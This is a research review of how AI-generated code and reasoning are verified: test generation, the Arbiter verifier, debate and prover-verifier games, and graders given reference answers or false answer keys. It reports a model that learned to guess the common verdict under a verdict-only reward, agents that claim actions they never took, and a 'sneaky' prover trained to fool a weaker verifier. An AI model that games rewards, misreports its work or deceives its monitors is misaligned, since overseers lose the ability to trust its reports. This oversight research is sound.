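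The expected outputs come from running up to eight correct, human-written programs from contest archives on every input. The method accepts their outputs if two of the programs agree on more than 90 per cent of the inputs. About a third of the problems that He and colleagues collected had no such program, so they dropped those. The finished set has 26,600 problems and cost about 23 cents per problem in model fees.

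To find out which programs were correct, He and colleagues submitted them to the contest site or ran the official tests where those were public. The figures below show what percentage of the passing programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, were correct.

| Tests | Second-easiest level | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| TACO's tests | 76.0 | 17.8 |
| CodeContests' tests | 63.9 | 10.8 |
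| HARDTESTGEN, directly written inputs only | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| The same plus inputs from random generators | 53.2 | 47.7 |
| The same plus inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 95.0 | 55.9 |

The bottom three rows get their expected outputs from the same human programs, so the rise from 8.0 to 55.9 per cent in the figure for the hardest problems came from better inputs alone. Inputs are easy to invent, but useful ones require thinking about how a program might go wrong. A supervisor can have GPT-4o do most of that thinking for a few cents. The method also showed GPT-4o one of the correct human programs, which helped it write legal inputs, so the inputs aren't quite auxiliary information.

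Even so, models could not always find the right input. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) found that the models of its time were much worse than human experts at writing tests. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 on faulty programs that gave wrong answers, but only 20.9 on those that ran out of time, where the tester may need an input like the long chain in the tree example.

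The gain from HARDTESTGEN also depends on who wrote the programs. On the hardest problems, 82.4 per cent of the GPT-4o programs that passed its tests were correct, compared with 55.9 per cent for the small coding model. For human contestants, an average of 79.1 per cent of passing programs were correct across all difficulty levels, slightly below the 81.5 per cent for TACO's tests. However, HARDTESTGEN accepted 93 per cent of the correct human programs, while TACO's tests accepted 81 per cent. He and colleagues think the new tests are best at catching slow programs, which made up 30 per cent of the models' wrong programs and 15 per cent of the human ones.

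They also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once using TACO's tests to assign rewards and once using their own stronger tests. They then gave the untrained model and both trained versions ten attempts at each of 105 new problems. The untrained model solved 59 problems at least once, the version trained on TACO's tests solved 60, and the version trained on the stronger tests solved 68. Success rates on single attempts differed only slightly, at 38.5, 37.0 and 39.4 per cent respectively. The experiment was modest and the model small, but both versions trained on the same problems with the same settings, so the tests were the only planned difference.

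## What execution traces, self-written tests and critiques add

A supervisor without hidden tests still has the problem statement, the candidate program and a computer to run it on. The supervisor can produce auxiliary information by running the program, writing tests for it and asking another model to criticise it. An ideal observer would learn nothing new from this information, but it saves a verifier with limited resources some computationally demanding work.

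### The work that each aid saves

An execution trace saves the verifier from simulating the program. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes a contest program that may have to make 18.75 million small updates on its largest input. A computer ran a test of that size in 0.088 seconds. Writing out the updates at ten words each could take a language model almost 190 million words. The trace is exact, but it covers only one input, so an error-free trace can mislead a verifier into accepting a faulty program.

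A self-written test saves the verifier from reasoning about every possible input. The verifier chooses an input, sometimes after reading the candidate's code, and usually gets the expected output from a slow, simple program. A correct program can fail if the input is illegal or the expected output is wrong, and a wrong program can pass if the test and the candidate are based on the same misreading of the problem.

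A critique saves the verifier from searching for the flaw. Suppose a solution has sixty steps, one of which is wrong, and the verifier has time to check six. Six steps chosen at random will include the wrong one a tenth of the time. If a critique names the wrong step, the verifier needs to check only that step. If a critique flags a sound step in a correct solution, checking it takes little time, but a verifier that trusts the critique without checking will reject the solution. A critique that reports no flaw is harder to use, since confirming it would mean checking all sixty steps.

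In a debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The judge can focus on the points they dispute. Debate fails if neither model notices a flaw, or if the judge cannot settle the disputed point and sides with the more persuasive speaker.

### A verifier that runs its own tests

Contest sites usually return a verdict or a score but not the input that caused a failure, and some limit the number of submissions. Deng and colleagues wanted a verifier that gives more detail without using up submissions, so they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and called the result Arbiter. Arbiter receives the problem statement and one candidate program. It can write and run code in a sandbox, but it has no access to the official tests, a correct solution or the program that checks whether an input is legal.

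Arbiter finishes by submitting a verdict and a written diagnosis. If it identifies a possible bug, it normally adds a short program that prints one input that should make the candidate fail. A separate judge checks that this input is legal, then runs the candidate and a reference solution on it, without returning the result to Arbiter.

Deng and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks. They made USACO-Judge from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). It contains 900 programs that five language models and five human competitors wrote for 39 problems, and a third of the programs are correct. UOJ-Bench has 1,525 faulty programs from a public contest site, and 1,046 of them had passed the site's standard tests before other users found inputs that made them fail.

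Without tools, the untrained Qwen model found a working counterexample for 16.10 per cent of the faulty programs in the two benchmarks. This rose to 40.61 per cent with tools and 62.67 per cent after training. On USACO-Judge, the model with tools gave the right verdict 71.41 per cent of the time before training and 87.41 per cent afterwards. The table compares the model with larger ones that had no special training for this task. The verdict figures in the table are averages across easy and hard problems, weighted by the number of programs in each group.

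| Verifier | Ran code | Faulty programs broken (%) | Correct verdicts on USACO-Judge (%) | Output cost per program ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 81.5 | 91.9 | 0.291 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 75.7 | 86.1 | 1.132 |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 66.3 | 84.7 | 0.255 |
| Arbiter | Yes | 62.7 | 87.4 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 57.8 | 83.2 | 0.030 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 51.9 | 85.2 | 0.074 |
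| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 40.6 | 71.4 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 31.3 | 70.6 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | 16.1 | 65.1 | 0.001 |

On USACO-Judge, the untrained Qwen model without tools did no better than a verifier that rejected everything, which would be right about 66.7 per cent of the time. Tools improved its overall score, but it still scored only 65.3 per cent on the hard problems. Training raised that figure to 84.5 per cent.

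Being able to run code raised the counterexample rate by about 25 points for both Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yet GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 found more counterexamples than Arbiter without running any code, so they can evidently often work out what a program will do from its source. The comparison doesn't include those three models with tools, so it is unclear how much they would gain. Arbiter's advantage over them is mainly its price. Its output costs less than half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5, excluding the cost of input and of running the tests.

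Training made the model look for counterexamples more often and choose better ones. On the hard USACO problems, it proposed one for 92 per cent of the faulty programs, up from 70 per cent. Of the legal inputs it proposed, 87 per cent made the program fail, up from 73 per cent.

### Why rewarding the verdict alone failed

In one training run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for deciding correctly whether to accept or reject a program. Of the 20,000 training programs, 85 per cent were wrong, so a model could be right that often by rejecting every program without testing it. The reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58 per cent. The model's average number of tool uses per attempt fell from 4.9 to less than one, so it had apparently learned to guess the more common verdict.

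Guessing an input that breaks a program is much harder, so Arbiter's final reward depends mostly on finding one. A correct rejection earns 0.05, a generator that runs 0.05, a legal input 0.10, breaking the program 0.75, and naming the right type of failure 0.05. A model that correctly rejects a program but cannot break it therefore gets at most 0.25.

A correct acceptance earns the full 1.00 without any such evidence, because no single input can show that a program is correct. Arbiter can still guess when it accepts a program, so its acceptances are less reliable than its counterexamples. On the hard USACO problems, 83 per cent of the programs it accepted were correct, and it accepted only 67 per cent of all correct programs.

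Deng and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong acceptance. In a comparison partway through training, the penalty raised the share of accepted hard programs that were correct from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent. But it also lowered the share of correct programs that the model accepted from 76.7 to 62.9 per cent, and the researchers left it out of the final version.

Arbiter uses no privileged information when it judges a program, but the judge that assigned rewards during its training had the official tests and a reference solution for every problem. A supervisor without these could run the same sandbox but couldn't train a verifier this way.

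### What the tests and diagnoses found

Arbiter sometimes found faults that the official tests had missed. One program received full marks for a USACO problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. For each group of cows with identical strategies, the program ran a loop whose length was the square of the group's size. Arbiter repaired a mistake in its own testing code, then compared the program with a slow solution on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then identified the loop and put all 200,000 cows into one group. This forced the program through 40 billion steps, far more than it could finish within the time limit.

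Another program with full marks used 0 to mean that no minimum had been set, although 0 was also a valid minimum. Arbiter exposed this bug with a 14-byte input. Random testing would probably not have found the cow example. In both cases, Arbiter chose the input by reading the candidate's code.

This may explain why Arbiter was better at picking the best of several programs than methods that rely on more general tests. Deng and colleagues had Qwen3-30B write 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench. A program picked at random was correct 66.2 per cent of the time. CodeT, an older method that uses model-written tests, reached 70.5 per cent, and Arbiter reached 82.6. A perfect selector would have reached 86.3, since for some problems none of the 64 programs was correct. The CodeT figure comes from an earlier paper that used a different set of generated programs, and the methods used different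 amounts of computation, so the size of Arbiter's lead over CodeT is uncertain.

Three competitive programmers also checked 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses and judged 83 per cent of them correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 described a bug that nobody could confirm in a program with full marks, and 21 described how a program would run although it did not compile. The counterexample made the program fail for 72 per cent of the correct diagnoses and 10 per cent of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample therefore makes a diagnosis more credible, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

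The bug diagnosis helped models repair programs more than the counterexample did. Deng and colleagues gave two models Arbiter's verdict along with either the diagnosis or the code that generates the counterexample. The diagnosis led to higher scores in ten of twelve comparisons, and adding the generator to it did not consistently improve them. Most of the correct diagnoses pointed to the faulty code, whereas a model that receives a failing input still has to work out why the program fails.

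The Arbiter experiments also included the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. With Arbiter's feedback, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected 385.46 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. With the contest judge's feedback, it reached 334.6. Each request to the contest judge used up a submission, while Arbiter's reviews didn't count toward the limit. The comparison therefore shows how useful auxiliary feedback is when official verdicts are limited, but it doesn't show that Arbiter's verdicts are better than the official ones.

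### Checkers written before any attempt exists

Arbiter reads a candidate before choosing its tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which a model has to write the checking program before anyone has attempted the task. The tasks are jobs for AI agents, such as handling an airline refund or fixing a bug in a software project. Veritas is a harness, meaning the instructions and tools around a model. The model receives the task and the starting state of the environment, but no reference solution, official tests or sample attempts.

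Veritas gives an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence that the finished checker will receive, a searchable library of rules for fields such as finance and airline operations, and nine short principles for writing checkers. One rule is that the final state of the environment outweighs what the agent being checked said. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, but the database shows whether it did.

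Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with those of each benchmark's official checker, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If half the verdicts on each side were passes, a kappa of 0.79 would mean agreement on about 89 per cent of attempts, and a kappa of 0.47 on about 73 per cent. A missing verdict counts as an error. The model was GLM-5.2 throughout.

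| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best of seven other harnesses | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Airline and bank customer service | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in real software | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

The wide range within each row shows how much the result depends on the instructions and tools around the model. Veritas's lead over the best alternative is small. With the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's harness beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared.

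The checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checkers accepted only 45 per cent of the reference solutions. An author who has never seen a correct solution can easily require a detail that the task leaves open. On one task, checkers written with two rival harnesses required an exact answer that was only a guess, and they rejected the reference solution because it differed.

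Giving the model more material without guidance on how to use it made this problem worse. Without the nine principles, Veritas's kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the plain agent it was built on. The model wrote more checks, and those checks rejected more correct attempts.

A better approach is to construct an input whose answer the tester knows in advance. In one scientific task, a program had to locate damage in a plate. The plain agent's checker tested only whether the program could be called correctly, and it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. Veritas's checker simulated damage at chosen points and compared the program's answers with those points, so it needed neither a reference solution nor a second program.

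These checkers were written from slightly more than the task alone. On τ²-bench, the task text includes the task author's note on what is being tested. The rule library has 19,603 entries, many of them from experts' marking criteria, and includes requirements that the task doesn't state. Those rules are auxiliary for an airline, which already knows its own baggage policy, but a supervisor without the policy can't reconstruct it from a customer's request. Most of the attempts were also artificial, such as a reference solution with one line removed, and real mistakes may be harder to catch.

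### When a log misleads the judge

Extra material can also make a verifier worse. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) found this with judges of generated video. The systems it studied plan a scene, call a video generator, and ask a model to judge whether the clip meets the request. The judge often receives the agent's log as well as the video. This log is often called an execution trace, but it differs from the trace of a program run. In the log, "Status: success" means that the generator returned a file, not that the file shows the right events.

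Xu used 109 clips made from requests for two events, such as picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In 59 of them, the second event never happened. The judges saw the same frames each time, with a log listing the second event as having happened, a log describing a different event, or no log.

| Judge | Failed clips accepted, no log (%) | Failed clips accepted, log claims success (%) | Same, when told to use only the frames (%) | Good clips accepted, no log (%) | Good clips accepted, log contradicts (%) |
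|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 78 | 63 | 96 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19 | 90 | 54 | 96 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 83 | 41 | 82 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 14 | 12 | 98 | 90 |

The three open models largely accepted the log as true, and telling them to ignore it helped only partly. These judges could not reliably disregard unhelpful material, although the theory of usable information assumes that an observer always can. The log barely affected GPT-5.4-mini, or GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which were tested on smaller samples. Since GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B were about equally accurate without a log, Xu suggests that the models had learned to rely on logs to different degrees. The evidence comes from one family of open models and clips that Xu labelled, so it doesn't show that open models in general have this weakness.

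A log entry that only repeats the plan is the same for a good clip and a failed one made from that plan, so it cannot help a judge tell them apart. An entry from a checker that looked at the clip can help, but only as far as the checker is reliable. In a further test on 36 failed clips, the 32B judge accepted 25 per cent when the log contained just the plan and a success status. When the log also contained the weaker 8B model's verdict, the 32B judge repeated that model's mistakes and accepted 69 per cent.

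These errors are harmful in a system that regenerates rejected clips, because it never retries a clip that the judge wrongly accepts. With the plain log, the 8B judge immediately accepted 72 per cent of the failed clips, so at most 28 per cent of them could be corrected, however good the rest of the system was.

Xu's solution is to decide in advance what evidence each requirement needs. The judge receives only the frames when a question is about what happens in the clip, and only the log when it is about something like whether the agent wrote a plan first. This raised the share of clips that ended up correct to 86 per cent with the 8B judge and 92 per cent with the 32B judge. The cost per clip roughly tripled with the 8B judge because the system now regenerated failed clips.

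### When the verifier is a person

A person who judges the work of a capable AI system is also a verifier with limited means. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge such work when checking it directly would be too hard or too expensive. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) discusses critique, debate and prover-verifier games as such methods. Each uses a capable model to produce something that a weaker judge can check.

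In many debate experiments, the judge was at a different kind of disadvantage because the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. In the version described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters could support their claims with certified quotes from the story. The alternative to debate was "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single adviser who has a 50 per cent chance of defending the wrong answer. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to win debates made a judge model more accurate, which earlier attempts had not clearly shown.

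Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that most of the debate studies used hidden stories, while their own experiments on mathematics involved a gap in capability. When the story is hidden, a quote gives the judge a fact that it could not have worked out but can easily understand. A judge who lacks mathematical ability already has the whole problem and solution, and needs help following them. Success with hidden stories is therefore weak evidence about judges who lack ability.

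Kenton and colleagues ran debates in several domains in 2024. Recchia and colleagues cite this work among studies in which debate helped judges more than a single adviser did, and more capable debaters made the same judge more accurate. Recchia and colleagues also warn that this trend could break down on harder problems if the debaters can no longer fully explain their reasoning.

More recent experiments have tested judges whose weakness is reasoning. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used questions about code, logic and mathematics, with pairs such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. They found that debate improved on consultancy only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. This makes sense if debate narrows the question, because the judge still has to settle what remains. The debater and judge in each pair they list come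 from the same model family, so the results may not apply to a human judge or an unrelated model.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a less successful attempt to help people judge code. People with no programming experience were asked which of two outputs a function would produce for a given input. They heard either a debate or a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Running the function would have settled the question, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future in which AI systems understand things that even experts don't. They dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether debate can help people judge programs.

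A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* includes 1,266 usable arguments about whether particular Python programs are correct. Some correctly conclude that a program is wrong but locate the error in a part that works. A study that counts only verdicts would treat such an argument as a success, although a judge who relied on it would not know what was wrong with the program. The data set therefore also includes experts' explanations of where the faulty arguments go wrong.

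### Training solutions to be easy to check

Prover-verifier games change the candidate solution itself. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

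The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller verifier, in several rounds:

1. They trained the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its "helpful" role, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it had to write wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
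3. They added these solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round.

The sneaky solutions exposed the mistakes the verifier was missing, which pushed the helpful prover towards solutions that a weak reader could confirm were correct. Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, although the researchers describe that part as a pilot study with design flaws.

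The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. The method worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds.

The helpful prover never solved as many problems as the model trained only for correct answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax." The method also still needs an answer key, because in every round the researchers used the known answers to decide which solutions were correct, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover.

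## What a reference answer does to a grader

Language models usually grade other models' work more accurately when they have a reference answer, but the reason is less clear. A grader with the answer might follow the work better, or it might compare the last line with the reference and largely ignore the rest. Most benchmark scores would improve either way, because solutions with right answers usually have sound reasoning.

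### How much a reference helps

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou and colleagues asked graders which of two models' responses to a question was better. The graders had no special training for the task, and they judged with or without extra material such as a reference answer or advice on rating.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses, a grader scores a point when it picks the response that people preferred. Rating guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 88.1 to 94.4 per cent, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 82.1 to 88.0, about what Pro scored without them. Gemini Pro wrote the guidelines for the ordinary chat and safety questions after reading 20 rated responses from each subset. The researchers wrote one guideline by hand for the harder chat questions and the reasoning questions. A guideline drawn from a benchmark's own ratings partly describes what its raters like,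 much as an olympiad marking scheme describes how examiners divide the points. Since these guidelines were not answer keys, the result is little evidence of whether an answer key helps a grader judge correctness.

Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, gives a better comparison because Zhou and colleagues tested each kind of material separately. About five people rated each pair of responses on a seven-point scale. The figures below are Spearman correlations between the grader's ratings and the average human rating, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

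| Extra material | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| Rating guideline | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| Image caption | 0.323 | 0.346 |
| Caption and guideline | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Reference answer | 0.492 | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.571 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.578 | 0.638 |

By itself, the reference answer raised the correlation by 0.21 for Flash and 0.30 for Pro, while the caption raised it by 0.04 and 0.07. Once a grader had the reference and the guideline, the caption added only about 0.01. For a supervisor who can make the captions but can't answer the questions, the reference is privileged information and the caption is auxiliary, so the privileged item by itself raised the correlation four or five times as much as the auxiliary one.

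That ratio probably overstates how much the reference answers helped. The captions were fairly weak auxiliary information, since they only described the image, and a critique of the two responses might have helped more. The human raters also saw the reference answers. If a reference was wrong or too narrow, raters and grader could make the same mistake, and the correlation would still rise.

The third benchmark was the olympiad part of MathOdyssey, where the grader received a full worked solution. Human experts compared 136 pairs of responses. With the solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose by 0.37, reaching 0.71, the highest of the five graders. GPT-4o gained the least, 0.18. A simple rule that checked only whether each final answer was correct reached 0.60, just 0.11 below the best language model, even though the models could also give credit for partial progress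 and good reasoning.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

A grader without a reference can look more reliable than it is. According to *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), its overall agreement with human annotators may be high even though it struggles on questions it could not answer itself. Suppose a grader can answer 80 out of 100 questions. If it agrees with people on 95 per cent of responses to those 80 questions and 60 per cent of responses to the other 20, its overall agreement is 88 per cent. Its agreement would be lower on a harder set of questions, but a reader could not tell this from the overall figure alone.

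Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the grader a correct reference written by a person. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B, given better references, agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did when given synthetic ones. A synthetic reference is auxiliary information for anyone who has the model that wrote it, and it is likely to be wrong on the questions where the grader most needs help.

Many tasks, such as following instructions and summarising, have no single right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models as graders on such tasks. When the graders first wrote their own reference responses, they chose the same response as people 73.3 per cent of the time. Using references from GPT-4o, a stronger model, in the same prompt raised this only to 74.0 per cent.

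The instructions made more difference. With a new prompt, graders had to check facts against GPT-4o's reference and mark down material that went beyond it. Agreement rose to 79.1 per cent, compared with 73.7 for the researchers' own prompt without a reference. With another prompt, graders only had to pick the response more similar to the reference. Agreement was 77.7 per cent, so this comparison alone produced most of the improvement.

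Comparing an answer with a reference works badly when good answers can differ a lot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had language models look for errors in news summaries. Giving the model the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82 per cent of that gain. With only the reference, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it reached with neither. A likely reason is that a summary can truthfully report something the reference leaves out, and a model comparing the two treats the difference as an error. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference did help on questions with a single answer.

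### Right answers with faulty reasoning

To separate checking from comparing, an experimenter needs solutions that reach the right answer by a faulty argument. For example, a solution to the round-table problem might count 5! = 120 ways to seat the other five people and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to put Alice, Bob and Eve into three of the four gaps between them, then halve the product, 2880, because mirror images count as the same. This gives the correct answer, 1440, but five people at a round table leave five gaps, the 120 counts rotations as different, and the problem does not treat mirror images as the same. A grader that compares answers will accept this solution.

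*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases like this among mistakes that models make naturally. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step.

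To produce the labels, physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Physicists and models agreed 95.6 per cent of the time on whether the final answer was right. When both named a first false step, they named the same one only 51.4 per cent of the time, so the figures for locating errors are less reliable than the rest.

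Eight other models, or in one case a model checking partly its own work, then acted as monitors, meaning verifiers that look for errors in written reasoning. Each judged the solutions under several conditions:

- It had no reference answer.
- It had the reference answer, with a warning that the answer was unverified and might be wrong.
- It had the reference answer, certified as correct, with a warning that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.
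- It judged without the answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise its verdict.

The table gives averages over the eight monitors. "Recall" is the share of faulty solutions that a monitor flagged. The last column combines averages that Yeadon and colleagues published for four types of error.

| Reference answer | Balanced accuracy | First false step correctly located | Recall on the 24 faulty solutions with right answers |
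|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 0.261 | 0.52 |
| Unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 | 0.49 |
| Certified | 0.796 | 0.379 | 0.44 |
| Certified, after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 | 0.49 |

Certification raised balanced accuracy considerably, but almost all the improvement in catching errors was on solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 0.299. On the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, recall changed by −0.083 (95 per cent interval −0.196 to +0.030). Because the interval includes zero, this result doesn't establish that the key did harm, but it suggests that any benefit was small.

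Access to the certified answer nearly eliminated the gap between a weak monitor, Qwen3-32B, and a much stronger one, Fable 5. With the answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 5 flagged 98.8 per cent. Without it, their balanced accuracies were 0.528, which is close to guessing, and 0.844.

A rule that flags a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the key would score even better than the average monitor, although it ignores the physics and could never locate an error. It would catch the 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers, miss the 24 whose answers match the key, and pass all 130 sound solutions. Its recall would be 83/107 = 0.776, and its balanced accuracy would be (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888.

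The monitors did get better at locating errors, from 0.261 to 0.379, and the improvement remains after a correction for lucky guesses. If the reference answer shows that a solution is wrong, the verifier has grounds to keep checking its steps. But the share of faulty solutions in which the monitors flagged a step after the first false one also rose, from 0.209 to 0.347, which would fit a monitor that starts at the wrong conclusion and works backwards.

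### A key to the conclusion

A worked solution can be called correct because its final answer is right or because its argument is valid. A grader can tell whether the final answer is right by comparing it with an answer key, but the key provides only indirect evidence about the argument.

In the physics collection, 107 of the 237 solutions (45 per cent) contained an error. These were all 83 solutions with wrong answers and 24 of the 154 with right answers (16 per cent). For a verifier that can only compare answers, a mismatch therefore means an error is certain, while a match leaves a 16 per cent chance of one. On average, comparing answers reduces the uncertainty about whether a solution contains an error from 0.99 bits to 0.41. The comparison cannot reduce it further, because all 154 solutions with right answers match the key equally well.

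The answer key is thus privileged information about the conclusion. To find the 24 faulty arguments, a supervisor needs either a verifier that can follow the physics or different reference material, such as a reference proof, which has its own limits.

Whether this matters depends on what the supervisor wants. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) is mainly concerned with whether the final answer is correct. For that purpose, a right answer with flawed reasoning is dangerous because a judge that notices the flaw may reject the answer. The paper calls this the most critical case. Yeadon and colleagues worry about the opposite error. They want to know whether one AI system can oversee another by reading its reasoning. If the overseen system cheats but produces an acceptable result, a monitor that relies on the result would pass it.

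### What happens when someone swaps the key

The wrong-answer and right-answer solutions differ in more than their answers, which weakens the comparison between them. Errors that leave the answer intact may be harder to see. Yeadon and colleagues therefore retested seven of the eight monitors, keeping each solution fixed and changing only the answer given as correct in the prompt.

The first test used 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave the monitors a false key that certified each solution's own wrong answer. The share of solutions they flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true key and 0.389 lower than with no key, so the false key did more than cancel the benefit of a true one. In 177 cases, a monitor without a key had located the first false step exactly. The monitors passed the solution in only two of those cases when given the true key in a separate run, but in 98 when given the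 false key.

The next test used 50 sound solutions, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. When the wrong answer was certified as correct, the monitor flagged 58 percentage points more of the solutions. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, it blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the labels say that no step was wrong. The monitors made these complaints mostly because the last line did not match the certified answer, so a complaint about a specific step may not mean that the verifier checked that step.

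Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to a false answer key. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no key, and 27 per cent when it had a false key that matched the wrong answer. For Fable 5, the figures were 83 and 19 per cent.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The prompt told the monitors that the answer was known to be correct, and a solution that reaches a correct answer is much less likely to contain an error. A careful physicist who trusted the key would also check less closely, but should not drop an error already found or invent one. In ordinary use, trust in the key is sometimes misplaced, because real answer keys contain mistakes.

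### When the grader knows better

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which models ignore a false key. Thirteen models judged answers to general-knowledge and science questions after the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong one. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges had to mark answers by the reference supplied, so "Joyce John II" was now right and "Buffon" wrong. A judge that relied entirely on its own knowledge would mark both answers incorrectly and score zero, while one that rejected every answer would score 50 per cent.

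On SciQ, a set of science questions, randomly swapped references lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0 to 36.2. The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that plainly matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that matched the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the procedure, but often failed to when the reference contradicted their own answer.

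Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation that persists in larger models, but their figures suggest otherwise for newer models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four data sets. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on SciQ, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

It is also debatable whether every such failure is a fault. Lee and colleagues define a right verdict as one that agrees with the reference supplied. This rule makes sense when the reference is newer than the model's training data. But if the supervisor wants the true verdict and the key is wrong, a judge that accepts "Buffon" does better than one that follows the key.

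The difficulty of the questions may explain why the physics monitors relied too much on false keys while these judges relied on them too little. Most judges can answer common science questions, but even strong models fairly often get the physics questions wrong. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses for facts that change quickly, which models are likely to be less confident about. If models weigh a key against their own confidence, a false key will do the most damage on hard questions, where the verifier is least able to detect the error. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

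### Judging before seeing the key

An obvious remedy is to make the verifier commit to a judgment before it gets the answer. In the physics study, this gave the best result for locating errors, 0.418 compared with 0.379 when monitors had the certified answer from the start. Balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.783, because the monitors flagged more of the sound solutions. On the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, where the remedy is most needed, recall was 0.49 instead of 0.44. That difference is about one solution per monitor, which is too small to show that the remedy works on such cases.

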